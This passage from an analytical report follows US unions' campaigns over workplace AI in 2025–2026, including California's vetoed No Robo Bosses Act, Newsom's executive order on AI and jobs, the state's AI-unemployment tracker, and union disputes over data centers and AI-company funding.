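| Limits on AI at work | Consent to data collection; human review of automated decisions; a right to appeal; safety testing; whistleblower protection | Mostly new law, though a contract can give union members the same rights |
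| Creative work | No AI training on creative works without consent and payment | Bargaining with studios; copyright law for AI companies that have no contract with the union |
| Training | Joint labor-management programs and apprenticeships | Mostly bargaining, with public funding |
| Research | A required role for workers and unions in publicly funded AI research | Law or conditions on grants |
| Transparency and liability | Clear explanations; a right to override AI on professional grounds; financial penalties for harm | Law for liability and penalties; bargaining could secure the right to override |
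| Government purchasing | No public money for unsafe systems; negotiation with unions before agencies adopt AI | Law or agency policy, plus bargaining with public employers |
| Civil rights and democracy | No discriminatory algorithms; serious consequences for using AI to undermine elections | Enforcement of civil rights law; new law where it falls short |

Bargaining comes first in the document, but much of the rest depends on legislation. For instance, a contract with an employer can't make a software maker liable for harm.

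The document's principles mostly address ordinary harms such as unfair dismissals, unsafe work quotas and stolen creative work, although Gonzalez called unregulated AI an existential threat to "humanity" in the release. They do not include a ban on AI or a limit on its capabilities. Under the principles, the public should be able to shape "how, when and if" new technology is deployed. The "if" would allow the public to refuse some uses entirely, which is compatible with Shuler's claim not to be anti-technology but may be more than an employer expects.

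The principles also lack detail. For instance, they require humans to "meaningfully review" automated decisions, but don't define meaningful review. A bill has to be more precise, and California's legislature had just passed one, which Governor Newsom vetoed two days before the federation launched its agenda. Ed Wytkind, then interim head of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, told The Verge that the veto was disappointing but would not stop the federation from continuing to take such bills to state legislatures (*Major federation of unions calls for ‘worker-centered AI’ future*, 2025).

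### California's No Robo Bosses Act

Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026) contains the state senate's official analysis of the final version.

SB 7 covered automated decision systems, which it defined as computational processes, based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that produce a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output had to assist or replace human judgment and materially affect people. The definition excluded spam filters, antivirus software, calculators and databases, among other things, but it could still cover fairly ordinary statistical software that most people wouldn't call AI. California law already used the same definition for an inventory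 of high-risk systems in state agencies.

The bill would have required a warehouse, for example, to give its workers a written notice in plain language at least 30 days before it began using software to measure how fast they packed orders and recommend whom to dismiss. The notice would have had to state who made the software, what data it would use and which kinds of decisions it might affect. If the software set or measured a quota, the notice would also have had to describe the quota and what could happen to a worker who missed it.

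The warehouse could not then have dismissed someone based solely on the software's recommendation. If it relied primarily on the recommendation, a human reviewer would have had to examine it and gather any other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the worker's personnel file. A worker dismissed this way would have received a second notice disclosing the software's role and naming a contact. The worker could also have requested a copy of the previous 12 months of data behind the decision.

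Other provisions would have stopped employers from using these systems to infer a worker's religion or other protected characteristics, or to identify and punish workers who exercised legal rights such as organizing. Employers also could not have used customer ratings as the systems' only or primary input. The bill covered public and private employers, and independent contractors as well as employees. Covering contractors mattered to drivers for app-based companies, who can lose their work when a company "deactivates" their accounts.

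The human review rule would have applied only when an employer relied "primarily" on the software, so a manager could have avoided it by claiming to have given the recommendation a little less weight. Even when the rule applied, a reviewer could have agreed with the software every time. The civil penalty was $500, and workers could not have sued under the bill themselves. The state labor commissioner or a public prosecutor would have had to act for them, and could also have sought an injunction and punitive damages in court. The commissioner expected to spend about $603,000 on enforcement in the first year and warned that "more than a few dozen" complaints a year would require more money, in a state with nearly 17 million wage and salary workers.

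Before passing SB 7, legislators removed provisions that would have let workers appeal a decision, correct mistaken data and sue, along with the rules for software vendors. The bill as passed therefore fell short of the AFL-CIO's own principles, which call for a right to appeal.

The bill would have given unions leverage in bargaining. A union contract could waive the bill's requirements, but only if the waiver was explicit and the contract provided its own protection from algorithmic management. An employer that wanted a waiver would have had to negotiate that protection with the union.

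Supporters included dozens of unions inside and outside the AFL-CIO, the California Democratic Party, the Consumer Federation of California and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The California Chamber of Commerce, dozens of local chambers, Uber and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it. So did associations of hospitals, grocers and retailers. Some opponents were public employers, including the California State Association of Counties.

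The employers' coalition argued that the definitions would cover minor decisions about schedules and tasks, and that customer reviews might be the only available measure of a contractor's performance. It also objected to private lawsuits and to the right to correct data, which it said would let a worker rewrite the record of every late arrival. Legislators conceded those last two points before the bill reached Newsom.

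The Assembly passed SB 7 by 45 to 17 on September 11, 2025, and the Senate passed it by 28 to 9 the next day. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate vote exceeded that threshold by one, but the Assembly vote fell nine short.

### Newsom's veto and the law he signed

Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13. He wrote that he shared McNerney's concern that unregulated use of these systems can harm workers, but objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools." He has a point about the breadth. Work schedules counted as employment-related decisions, so a shop that used software to recommend shifts could have had to send notices. But sending a notice is not a heavy burden, and the duty applied only to decisions that materially affected workers.

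Newsom also called the restrictions on employers too broad, citing the rule on customer ratings. He argued that ratings can help employers reward good workers, and that legislation should address specific cases of unfair use. SB 7 would still have allowed ratings as a secondary factor, but this was probably his best objection, because employers may have little other evidence of performance in some jobs.

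His last reason was that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency would "partially" cover the use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He wanted to see how well those rules worked before signing a new law. He said they would help workers understand how such systems used their data. That is less than SB 7's central protection, which required a person to be involved in the decision to fire someone. He raised no specific objection to that protection in his message, so there was room for a narrower bill, and unions backed a successor, SB 947, in 2026.

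CalChamber (2025) thanked the governor for hearing the concerns of a "broad, diverse coalition" and offered to work on a more targeted approach. The veto was a clear win for employers, but only part of Newsom's record on AI that season.

Two weeks earlier, Newsom had signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. It requires large developers to have protocols for preventing their systems from causing a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack or a large-scale hack, according to the Associated Press. PYMNTS reports that the law is also meant to make developers more transparent about safety risks and give whistleblowers more protection, which partly met one of the AFL-CIO's demands. The law does not protect workers, such as those in warehouses, whose employers use software to decide whom to dismiss.

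TIME's profile refers to Newsom's "opposition to regulating AI," which is wrong as a general description. Newsom signed SB 53, which regulates the companies at the center of the industry, while those companies were asking Washington to keep states from regulating them. But that October he vetoed another prominent AI bill, which would have restricted companion chatbots for minors and which technology groups had fought, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). His three decisions are consistent with accepting transparency rules for a few large developers but resisting limits on how AI products are used, though three bills are too few to establish that pattern.

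The phrase is easier to defend from the unions' point of view. The California federation sponsored a bill to regulate employers' use of AI and accepted large cuts to it. Both houses passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it. TIME could fairly have said that he had opposed the AI regulation that unions most wanted.

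## February to August 2026: The warning to Newsom and his executive order

After Newsom vetoed SB 7, California's unions had little leverage over him in the state, because he was starting his last year as governor and term limits kept him from running again. But his likely presidential run in 2028 gave them some, and on February 4, 2026, union leaders from five states came to Sacramento to use it.

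### The news conference in Sacramento

Shuler spoke near the state Capitol with Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California federation, and the heads of four other state federations. The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* lists the four as Charlie Wishman of Iowa, Susie Martinez of Nevada, Yvonne Brooks of Georgia and Braxton Winston II of North Carolina. A version of CalMatters' report in the Mountain View Voice says five, presumably counting California. The version in The Mendocino Voice (2026) gives the AFL-CIO 2.3 million members, but that is the California federation's membership, and the national federation has more than six times as many.

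Gonzalez made the most pointed remarks about Newsom's campaign. She doubted that union members would be very motivated to "walk precincts," or knock on doors, for a candidate who wouldn't engage with them about what was taking their jobs. She said Newsom "cannot spend his time waiting to be done in California" and expect nobody to ask about AI and the technology billionaires. That remark appears in the opening of a Los Angeles Times report, which a California state senator's website reproduces under the title *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence*.

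Shuler's published remarks are more general. She said that decisions being made now about AI would shape the next fifty years, and told politicians to "bring us to the table now, not after the fact." She also said that 80% of Americans wanted "common-sense guardrails." The number matches a Gallup poll from September 2025, in which 80% favored regulation to protect them from AI even if it slowed innovation. The poll question was too broad to show how many people support the unions' particular bills.

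None of these remarks is a promise to oppose Newsom, but by May a CalMatters story was reporting that Shuler and the others had "pledged to pull support" if he didn't take steps to protect workers (KPBS's *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways* (2026)). They may have been that blunt, though their published quotations are softer. Gonzalez announced that her federation would sponsor or support two dozen bills that year and called on Newsom to back them, but she doesn't seem to have told him how many he had to sign.

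The visitors' home states made the warning more serious. Democrats choose their presidential nominee state by state, and a candidate who does badly in the early contests often runs out of money before the rest vote. Iowa traditionally votes first, although the party demoted it in 2024, and Nevada has been among the early states since 2008. Georgia and North Carolina were competing to vote early in 2028. Unions can have a lot of influence in early contests because turnout is low and candidates need volunteers. Wishman said Newsom should expect questions from Iowa's union members about his record on protecting workers from AI.

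The leaders also pointed to Newsom's close ties to Silicon Valley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). The ties are personal as well as political, since Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child.

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that no governor had done more to regulate AI in a way that "protects workers without killing jobs or innovation." The state had reason to be careful because it faced a projected deficit of $18 billion and relied increasingly on AI for tax revenue. Julie Salley, a consultant to a state assembly committee, told students that week that she "wouldn't want to be the governor who caused a recession," especially before a run for federal office.

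### Whether the campaign was Shuler's or Gonzalez's

TIME presents the event as the first move in Shuler's plan, but most of the evidence suggests it was Gonzalez's initiative. Her federation organized it, according to Dan Walters's CalMatters column *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance* (2026), and the background paper for the event cited the SB 7 veto. It was also her job to get the bills through the California legislature, where she had once served.

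Her members were also worried about AI before the national campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) described California unions' fear that AI would replace jobs. It was published just after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI and Meta opposed. Newsom told a Salesforce conference that month, "I want to maintain our dominance."

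Shuler brought national influence to the campaign. A California union leader has little influence over a presidential candidate in Iowa, and the AFL-CIO reserves presidential endorsements for the national federation. The federation's task force on state AI laws, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) dates to July 2025, had also been bringing state leaders together for half a year. The February event is probably best described as a California campaign that Gonzalez ran and Shuler backed because it suited a national strategy, so calling it Shuler's "plot" credits her with Gonzalez's work.

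### What Newsom ordered

Newsom signed Executive Order N-6-26 on May 21, fifteen weeks after the news conference. An executive order directs the agencies under a governor's control, and this one places no new duties on private employers. The text, the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), ends by stating that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state. It has 14 provisions:

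| No. | Task | Kind of task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review research on AI and jobs, including early warning signs | Study | August 19 |
| 2 | Recommend updates to the state's law on layoff notices | Study | November 17 |
| 3 | Review severance, payment in company stock and subsidized jobs; plan wider use of work sharing, an alternative to layoffs; expand public service openings; recommend better links to training | Mostly study | November 17 |
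| 4 | Review how union contracts deal with AI | Study | October 15 |
| 5 | Review job training programs; write an AI "playbook" for local workforce boards | Study and action | October 15 for the review |
| 6 | Summarize what businesses say about technology's part in hiring decisions | Action | Twice a year through 2027 |
| 7 | Launch a dashboard on AI and employment | Action | August 19 |
| 8 | Work with regions that have persistently high unemployment | Action, where practicable | None |
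| 9 | Suggest ways to steer AI toward the public good | Study | October 15 |
| 10 | Evaluate employee ownership and support it where appropriate | Mostly study | None |
| 11 | Help small businesses adopt AI | Action | None |
| 12 | Expand on-the-job training and preparation for new technology at colleges | Request | None |
| 13 | Use one online platform to help people find social services | Action | None |
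| 14 | Take account of the state's public consultation on AI | Action | None |

Nearly all the subjects closest to the unions' demands are in the study category. One is the WARN notice. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. California's version applies to employers with at least 75 workers and also covers relocations. A California warehouse with 300 workers that dismisses 60 of them in one month must warn them and the state. If it dismisses ten a month for six months, it probably doesn't have to, and a company that only stops hiring never does. AI could easily reduce a workforce in these ways without triggering a notice. The order asks for recommendations on making the notices a better source of "early warning data."

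The severance provision is also only a request for advice. The labor agency is to review severance and other compensation, such as company stock, and to compare practices in other countries where it can. SEIU Local 1000, a union of state workers, told its members that the order requires agencies to prepare "support like improved severance packages." That overstates the provision, since the agency could complete the review without anyone's severance improving.

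Newsom's press release, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (California Governor's Office, 2026), also claims slightly more than the order contains. It lists "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state will explore, but the phrase doesn't appear in the order. Universal basic capital usually means giving everyone a stake in assets such as company shares, whereas a universal basic income would give them cash. The order's nearest provision concerns employee-owned companies, which mainly benefit the people who work for them.

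The order's most radical idea is in its provision on the public good, which raises the possibility of "voluntary or mandatory programs" to direct part of AI companies' revenue to uses of AI that the market wouldn't otherwise pay for. The money would support AI projects, so it wouldn't necessarily reach people who had lost their jobs. Here too, the agency only has to give Newsom options.

### Which deadlines the state met

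The state launched the dashboard on June 25, eight weeks early, according to the California Governor's Office's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool to monitor* (2026). The employment department later dated the launch to July, when the monthly updates began. Researchers at the California Policy Lab, part of the University of California, built the dashboard with the department. Their accompanying report acknowledges a Sloan Foundation grant with 2025 in its reference number, so the project was probably under way before the unions issued their warning. That would explain how it was ready five weeks after the order.

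The other deadlines are harder to check, because the order requires agencies to send their reviews to the governor but not to publish them. By early December the state did not appear to have published the research review, the October reviews or the advice on WARN notices, though the agencies may have delivered them all on time.

SB 951, a bill from the California federation's package, partly overtook the WARN advice. Newsom signed a version of it on September 30, seven weeks before the advice was due. The law firm Reed Smith had pointed out that this could happen while the bill was still pending. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the law requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure, but doesn't change the coverage thresholds, the 60-day period or the penalties. The advice could still be useful, because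 the warehouse that dismisses ten people a month would still have no notice to file.

Other work has been modest. The state put nearly $750,000 into an AI strategy for its 45 local workforce boards, or less than $17,000 per board, according to the California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*. It also announced a pilot "micro-credential program" of short courses in AI skills, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation’s First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026).

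### What the dashboard shows

The dashboard, the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, uses claims for unemployment insurance, which pays eligible laid-off workers up to $450 a week for as long as 26 weeks. Claimants choose their former occupation from a list, and the researchers match it to two scores for exposure to AI. The first estimates how much of the work people could do in half the time or less with a language model's help. The second reflects how often people use Anthropic's Claude for the occupation's tasks. The high-exposure group is the top quarter of scores and includes software developers and customer service representatives, while truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the bottom quarter.

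*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from occupations highly exposed to AI through May 2026. By one measure, those occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025. It also reports no statistically significant increase in the share of claims from AI-exposed workers.

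Some groups did see large increases. Monthly claims from high-exposure workers with bachelor's degrees rose from about 13,000 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They were still around 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, high-exposure claims rose by more than half and also remained elevated.

The 2023 peak is weak evidence that AI was responsible. Eight months is very little time for employers to adopt a new technology, reorganize around it and dismiss thousands of graduates, and technology companies were also laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants began rising several months before ChatGPT came out. Hyman and colleagues reasonably argue that the high numbers in 2025 and 2026 are harder to attribute to the pandemic, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused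 them. The California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* page warns that the data are a "descriptive signal, not causal evidence."

To check whether the tracker would pick up real AI layoffs, the researchers examined six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Before the layoffs, former employees of the six filed about 100 claims a week in total. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks, after adjustment for normal turnover.

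The tracker can therefore detect a large layoff at one company. It would miss a graduate whom nobody hires, or someone who loses a good job and quickly takes a worse one. It would also miss a freelance illustrator whose clients switch to AI, because self-employed people generally can't claim.

There was still no surge by October. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) put the seasonally adjusted three-month average of high-exposure claims at about 49,800 a month, down 1.3% from September. The measure based on Claude was higher, at 64,500, but had also fallen, by 2.0%.

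### Why other counts look worse

Employers' announcements are more alarming. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that advises companies and workers on layoffs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce. According to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, in the first 11 months of 2026, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said AI had returned as a reason for cuts in November after three quiet months, and that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing it along with technology companies.

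These announcements may exaggerate AI's role. An executive who overhired, or whose sales are weak, may find it easier to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. Other employers may prefer not to mention AI at all. Even if every announcement were accurate, 142,393 jobs would be about one in a thousand of the country's wage and salary jobs.

The announcements don't clearly contradict the tracker either. Its latest figures end in October, so they cover the quiet months but not the November announcements. Many of the workers affected won't have lost their jobs yet.

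Academic findings also differ, partly because the studies measure different things. Hyman and colleagues cite Yale Budget Lab work that found no national link between AI exposure and unemployment, and a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted AI. They also cite two studies, one by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen and one by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, that found disproportionate declines in entry-level jobs in exposed occupations.

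These results could all be right, since companies can hire fewer beginners for years without many layoffs or much change in total unemployment. The California researchers found no disproportionate rise in claims among younger workers, but this is weak evidence that younger workers are unaffected, because many haven't worked long enough to qualify. Most of the other studies date from 2025 and are a poor guide to layoffs in late 2026, because AI systems have become much more capable since then.

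The evidence so far gives only limited support to Gonzalez's claim that AI was already taking voters' jobs. It has little to do with her federation's other complaints. A worker whose employer uses software to watch for union organizing, or to set a pace that causes injuries, still has a job and has no reason to file for unemployment.

### Whether union pressure produced the order

Friess's description of the order closely follows Newsom's press release, including the phrase "first-of-its-kind." The release doesn't mention the unions' warning, though, and it quotes only Newsom and his wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom.

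The order's contents partly support a connection to the unions. The California federation's demands in February included advance notice of AI layoffs, and the order addresses the law on such notices. It also requires the labor agency to involve unions in its reviews of training and collective bargaining. The collective bargaining review is meant to find out "what can be learned from unionized workplaces." Newsom could have left that provision out, and including it suggests he wanted unions to like the order.

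The unions may also have influenced Newsom through the legislature. Two days before he signed the order, the state Senate passed a successor to SB 7. He might soon have to sign or veto another bill on the subject, which gave him a reason to show concern for workers beforehand. Ordering a study can also give a governor an excuse to postpone a law.

A wave of layoffs is another explanation. Meta had cut 8,000 jobs the day before, and Mark Zuckerberg cited AI in a memo to staff. Cisco and Block had also recently cited AI after laying off thousands of people, according to Piedmont Exedra, which carried the same CalMatters story as KPBS. Newsom's staff can't have written 14 provisions overnight, so the Meta cuts could explain at most the day he signed the order. The earlier layoffs could explain more than the timing. Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote SB 951, said in response to the order that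 people were reading every day about thousands more AI layoffs (Office of Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes' *Senator Reyes Issues Statement on Executive Order relating to Artificial Intelligence*).

Newsom was also paying attention to the subject before February 4. He had issued an order on generative AI in 2023, and in his State of the State address in January he said that no technology held "more promise and more peril" for jobs, the economy and the American way of life. On March 30 he signed another order, on the government's purchase and use of AI. Earlier in May he had opened the public consultation on AI's economic effects that the new order directs agencies to use.

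Surveys by Carnegie California and TechEquity in late 2025 had also found that a vast majority of Californians wanted protection from AI. When the dashboard came out, Insurance Journal's *California Government Launches AI Job Loss Tracker as Layoff Fears Grow* (2026) noted the mounting pressure on policymakers "to appear proactive."

His presidential ambitions are harder to separate from union pressure, because the unions' threat targeted those ambitions. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) predicted that candidates would struggle to satisfy both business-friendly Democrats and a progressive base increasingly hostile to AI. An order consisting mostly of studies suits someone in that position, since it acknowledges workers' fears and costs technology companies almost nothing.

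The people who had pressed Newsom didn't treat the order as a victory. Gonzalez called it welcome but not enough. Lola Smallwood-Cuevas, who chairs the state Senate's labor committee, called it "necessary and timely" but only a beginning in her office's statement, *Senator Smallwood-Cuevas Releases Statement on Governor’s Executive Order to Conduct Broad Review*. Around three weeks after the signing, Shuler criticized "a dearth of leadership" on AI from elected officials in comments to Axios. She was talking about politicians generally, but her complaint suggests she didn't think her campaign had just won Newsom over.

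The unions were probably one of several influences on Newsom, and the reviews of layoff notices and collective bargaining are the most likely signs of their influence. He might well have issued some order on AI and jobs in 2026 without them. When TIME published its profile on August 27, the legislature was still working on the bills the unions had asked him to support, so he hadn't yet had to sign or veto them.

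## June to August 2026: What the unions disagree about

The AFL-CIO opened its convention in Minneapolis seventeen days after Newsom signed his order on AI and jobs. Chrissy Lynch, who helps lead the federation's campaign for state AI laws, told Axios that the order was "not helpful" because it was "just more research." The federation's 65 affiliates mostly agreed that workers needed stronger rules, but agreed much less about data centers, which some build and others want to stop, and about taking money from AI companies.

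### What the delegates passed

The convention ran from June 7 to 10, according to SMART (2026), the union of sheet metal and transportation workers. The delegates' main decision on AI was part of Resolution 7, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (AFL-CIO, 2026). They endorsed the eight priorities the federation had published in October and promised a campaign for "worker-centered legislation in every state." They also demanded that both public and private employers bargain over AI, and that public agencies not use AI to decide people's rights or as an excuse to cut jobs.

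Other resolutions dealt with particular industries. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* includes one on human oversight of AI in veterans' services. Another supports bans on electronic shelf labels, which let a grocery store change its prices remotely, even though Shuler often says that labor isn't against technology.

Speakers were more hostile to the industry than the resolutions were. Jamie Brown of National Nurses United said the promise that technology would make work easier had "rung hollow." SAG-AFTRA tried to persuade workers outside Hollywood that they had the same problem as actors. The union warned in *SAG-AFTRA ‘On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace’* (2026) that "this is about you" if a company can harvest your data or train a system on your work.

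Sean McGarvey, the president of North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 construction unions, urged leaders to listen to members before making policy. He said that after the 1994 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, workers whose factories closed got college vouchers and advice to "go learn to code" (Gruenberg, 2026, *AFL-CIO labor panel delves into future of unions*). McGarvey was mocking that advice, and it sounds worse now that software developers are among the workers most exposed to AI.

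Affiliates don't have to follow a convention resolution, so the nurses' or electricians' unions may hold a different position from the one Shuler states for the federation. Several unions differ with the federation on data centers.

### Who wants to pause data centers

In March, Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the construction of data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, until federal safeguards were in place. Resolution 7 doesn't mention a pause. Delegates demanded union labor at every stage, from making the equipment to guarding the finished buildings, and laws requiring data centers to pay their fair share of energy and water costs. They left taxes to each state and asked that any subsidies come with labor standards and a way to recover the money.

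Shuler told Eleanor Mueller of the news site Semafor that delegates had debated the issue on the floor and reached "a unified approach." When Mueller suggested that Shuler would not support a moratorium, she answered, "No." But Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, said the resolution fell short, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). She wanted all the unions in one room to discuss how AI was affecting each industry. The main positions by the end of August were:

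| Organization | Position on a pause |
|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Shuler opposes one |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) | Opposes one; asked its members to lobby Congress |
| National Nurses United | Endorsed the Sanders bill |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Nelson wants a slowdown |
| American Federation of Teachers (AFT) | Does not support one |
| American Association of University Professors, part of the AFT | Endorsed the Sanders bill |
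| American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME) | Says its affiliates should consider supporting state and local pauses |

The flight attendants' position is unclear. They had not formally endorsed the bill by mid-June, but *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) listed them among its backers in August.

The Minneapolis convention settled little. Ten weeks later, AFSCME's delegates approved the union's *Data Centers* (2026), which says state and local pauses could give governments time to assess the effects of construction. AFSCME also promised to press its views within the AFL-CIO, so it regards the question as open.

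### What construction workers gain

The construction unions have a lot to lose from a pause. Data centers account for at least 40% of the hours that building trades members work in central Ohio, according to an estimate in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026). The share is at least half for IBEW Local 26, around Washington, D.C. After recruiting no apprentices for four years, a Boilermakers local in southwestern Pennsylvania was assembling a class of more than 200 to work on power plants and other projects.

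Data centers matter much less to construction as a whole. They accounted for 2.3% of US construction spending in the spring, when private companies were spending on them at a rate of about $50 billion a year. It is also unclear how many of the jobs go to union members. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union says its members work on more than 90% of data center projects, while a contractors' association estimates that about a third of the labor is union. Both could be right, because nonunion workers may do much of the other work on a project with union plumbers.

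Mark McManus, the plumbers' president, told Levy that if his union supported a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built." That argument was reasonable in May but has since weakened. By early December, five states had suspended approvals and about 700 cities and counties had passed bans or pauses, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). Don Slaiman, an IBEW official near Washington, argued more convincingly that saying no would send the work to states with weaker unions, which could still happen if only some states refuse.

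Sanders's political adviser, Faiz Shakir, objects that data centers create good jobs for a short time but eliminate many long-term ones. The short duration is less damaging than it sounds, since construction workers always move from one temporary project to the next and depend on their union to find them another. The loss of long-term jobs is a more serious objection, but it depends on how much work AI eventually replaces and whether stopping construction in the United States would prevent that.

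The nurses' case for a pause has a similar weakness. Brown complains that hospitals use AI to justify unsafe staffing and override nurses' judgment. A hospital could keep doing both with existing data centers. A pause makes more sense as leverage, because technology companies that want to build would have a reason to help Congress pass the safeguards.

### Power, water and tax breaks

Even unions that oppose a pause disagree about what to ask of data centers. Construction unions have lobbied against a proposal in Illinois that would have required data centers to supply their own energy, and against ending a sales tax exemption in Virginia. AFSCME opposes subsidies altogether, because they come out of the budgets that pay its members. The convention's wording on taxes calls for each state to work out what is fair, so both sides can keep their positions.

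Many residents near proposed sites object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution. Labor Notes cites a survey in which 75% of people opposed new data centers in their county. Union representatives are sometimes the only people to speak in favor of a project at crowded local meetings, and AI companies value this support. NABTU made agreements in 2026 with OpenAI, BlackRock and Meta to fund apprenticeships and increase union hiring. Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Meta partners with North America’s Building Trades Unions* that Meta's program arrived as public opinion was souring. Google gave $10 million to a union-backed program for training electricians.

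In September, the IBEW, the plumbers and three other unions went further and joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone in a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. The group plans campaigns in seven states to head off moratoriums, according to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026). Its own poll in Ohio found that 67% of people viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably. The poll also found that opinion reversed if data centers promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue, though a poll can't show whether people would believe that promise from an actual company.

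Some construction workers dislike the jobs themselves. An IBEW steward in California described 58-hour weeks on an Amazon site so crowded that workers yelled at one another to move ladders. An apprentice in Ohio said that contractors hired mostly apprentices and lower-tier temporary workers, with almost no experienced electricians to train them. Both spoke to Labor Notes under false names because union officers don't want members to criticize the projects publicly. The magazine interviewed members of nine locals, too few to tell how common these complaints are, but the workers' fear of speaking openly suggests that unions may hear fewer complaints than their members have.

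Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that local opposition puts construction unions in a good position to demand safety and job protection from AI companies, because the companies now need allies. A developer in Maryland promised a record $110 million for schools and amenities, and local politicians still put its project on hold. A company in that position might agree to better training and shorter workweeks in exchange for union support. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the labor organizer Stephen Lerner argues that unions should join the opposition instead, and that they have to choose a side now.

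### Money from AI companies

Teachers have had a different dispute. In July 2025 the AFT, which has nearly 1.9 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from three companies over five years. Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000, according to Fortune (2025). The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, which works out to less than $60 per teacher. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, traced the idea to the AFL-CIO's 2023 partnership with Microsoft.

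AFT called the arrangement "strategic necessity, not blind trust" in its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025). It argued that AI was coming to schools anyway and that the federal government didn't want to hear from teachers, so the union needed a say in the companies' decisions.

Members objected within weeks. On September 17, 2025, the Los Angeles and San Francisco locals voted to oppose the AFT's acceptance of the money. Two union representatives in New York wrote Weingarten an open letter, which one of them, Kyle DeAngelis, handed to her the same day. In *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten*, DeAngelis (2025) complained that the union had launched the academy with little input from ordinary members.

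In October, the AFT's California federation adopted a resolution calling the funding "a massive conflict of interest" (CFT, 2025). The federation barred its staff and officers from accepting pay from education technology companies and asked the AFT to disclose its legal and financial arrangements with those companies.

The critics mainly worry that a union funded by AI companies will go easy on those companies. The AFT's record since then doesn't fit that simple prediction. In May 2026, Weingarten called for keeping AI tools for students out of elementary schools, banning companion chatbots for children under 16, and taxing big technology companies. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, also reported her view that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the training curriculum. She said they had been slower to accept the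 academy's standards on safety and privacy because they would have to change their products.

So the money doesn't seem to have softened the union's demands, though nobody can know what the union would have asked for without it. The money hasn't given the union much influence over the products either. In July, Weingarten was still negotiating with the companies over privacy and other safeguards, according to *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026).

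Critics tried again at the AFT's convention that month. Their Resolution 50, which appears in AFT's *2026 Committee Reports Volume One* (2026), says close ties to AI companies are "corrupting the image and credibility of our union." It would have committed the AFT to seek a block on AI use until strict regulations passed. The committee recommended a rival resolution, which set Resolution 50 aside. On July 18, delegates adopted the rival, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. It promotes the academy as "trusted," but calls for research on AI without industry funding and for keeping companies that don't meet the union's standards out of schools.

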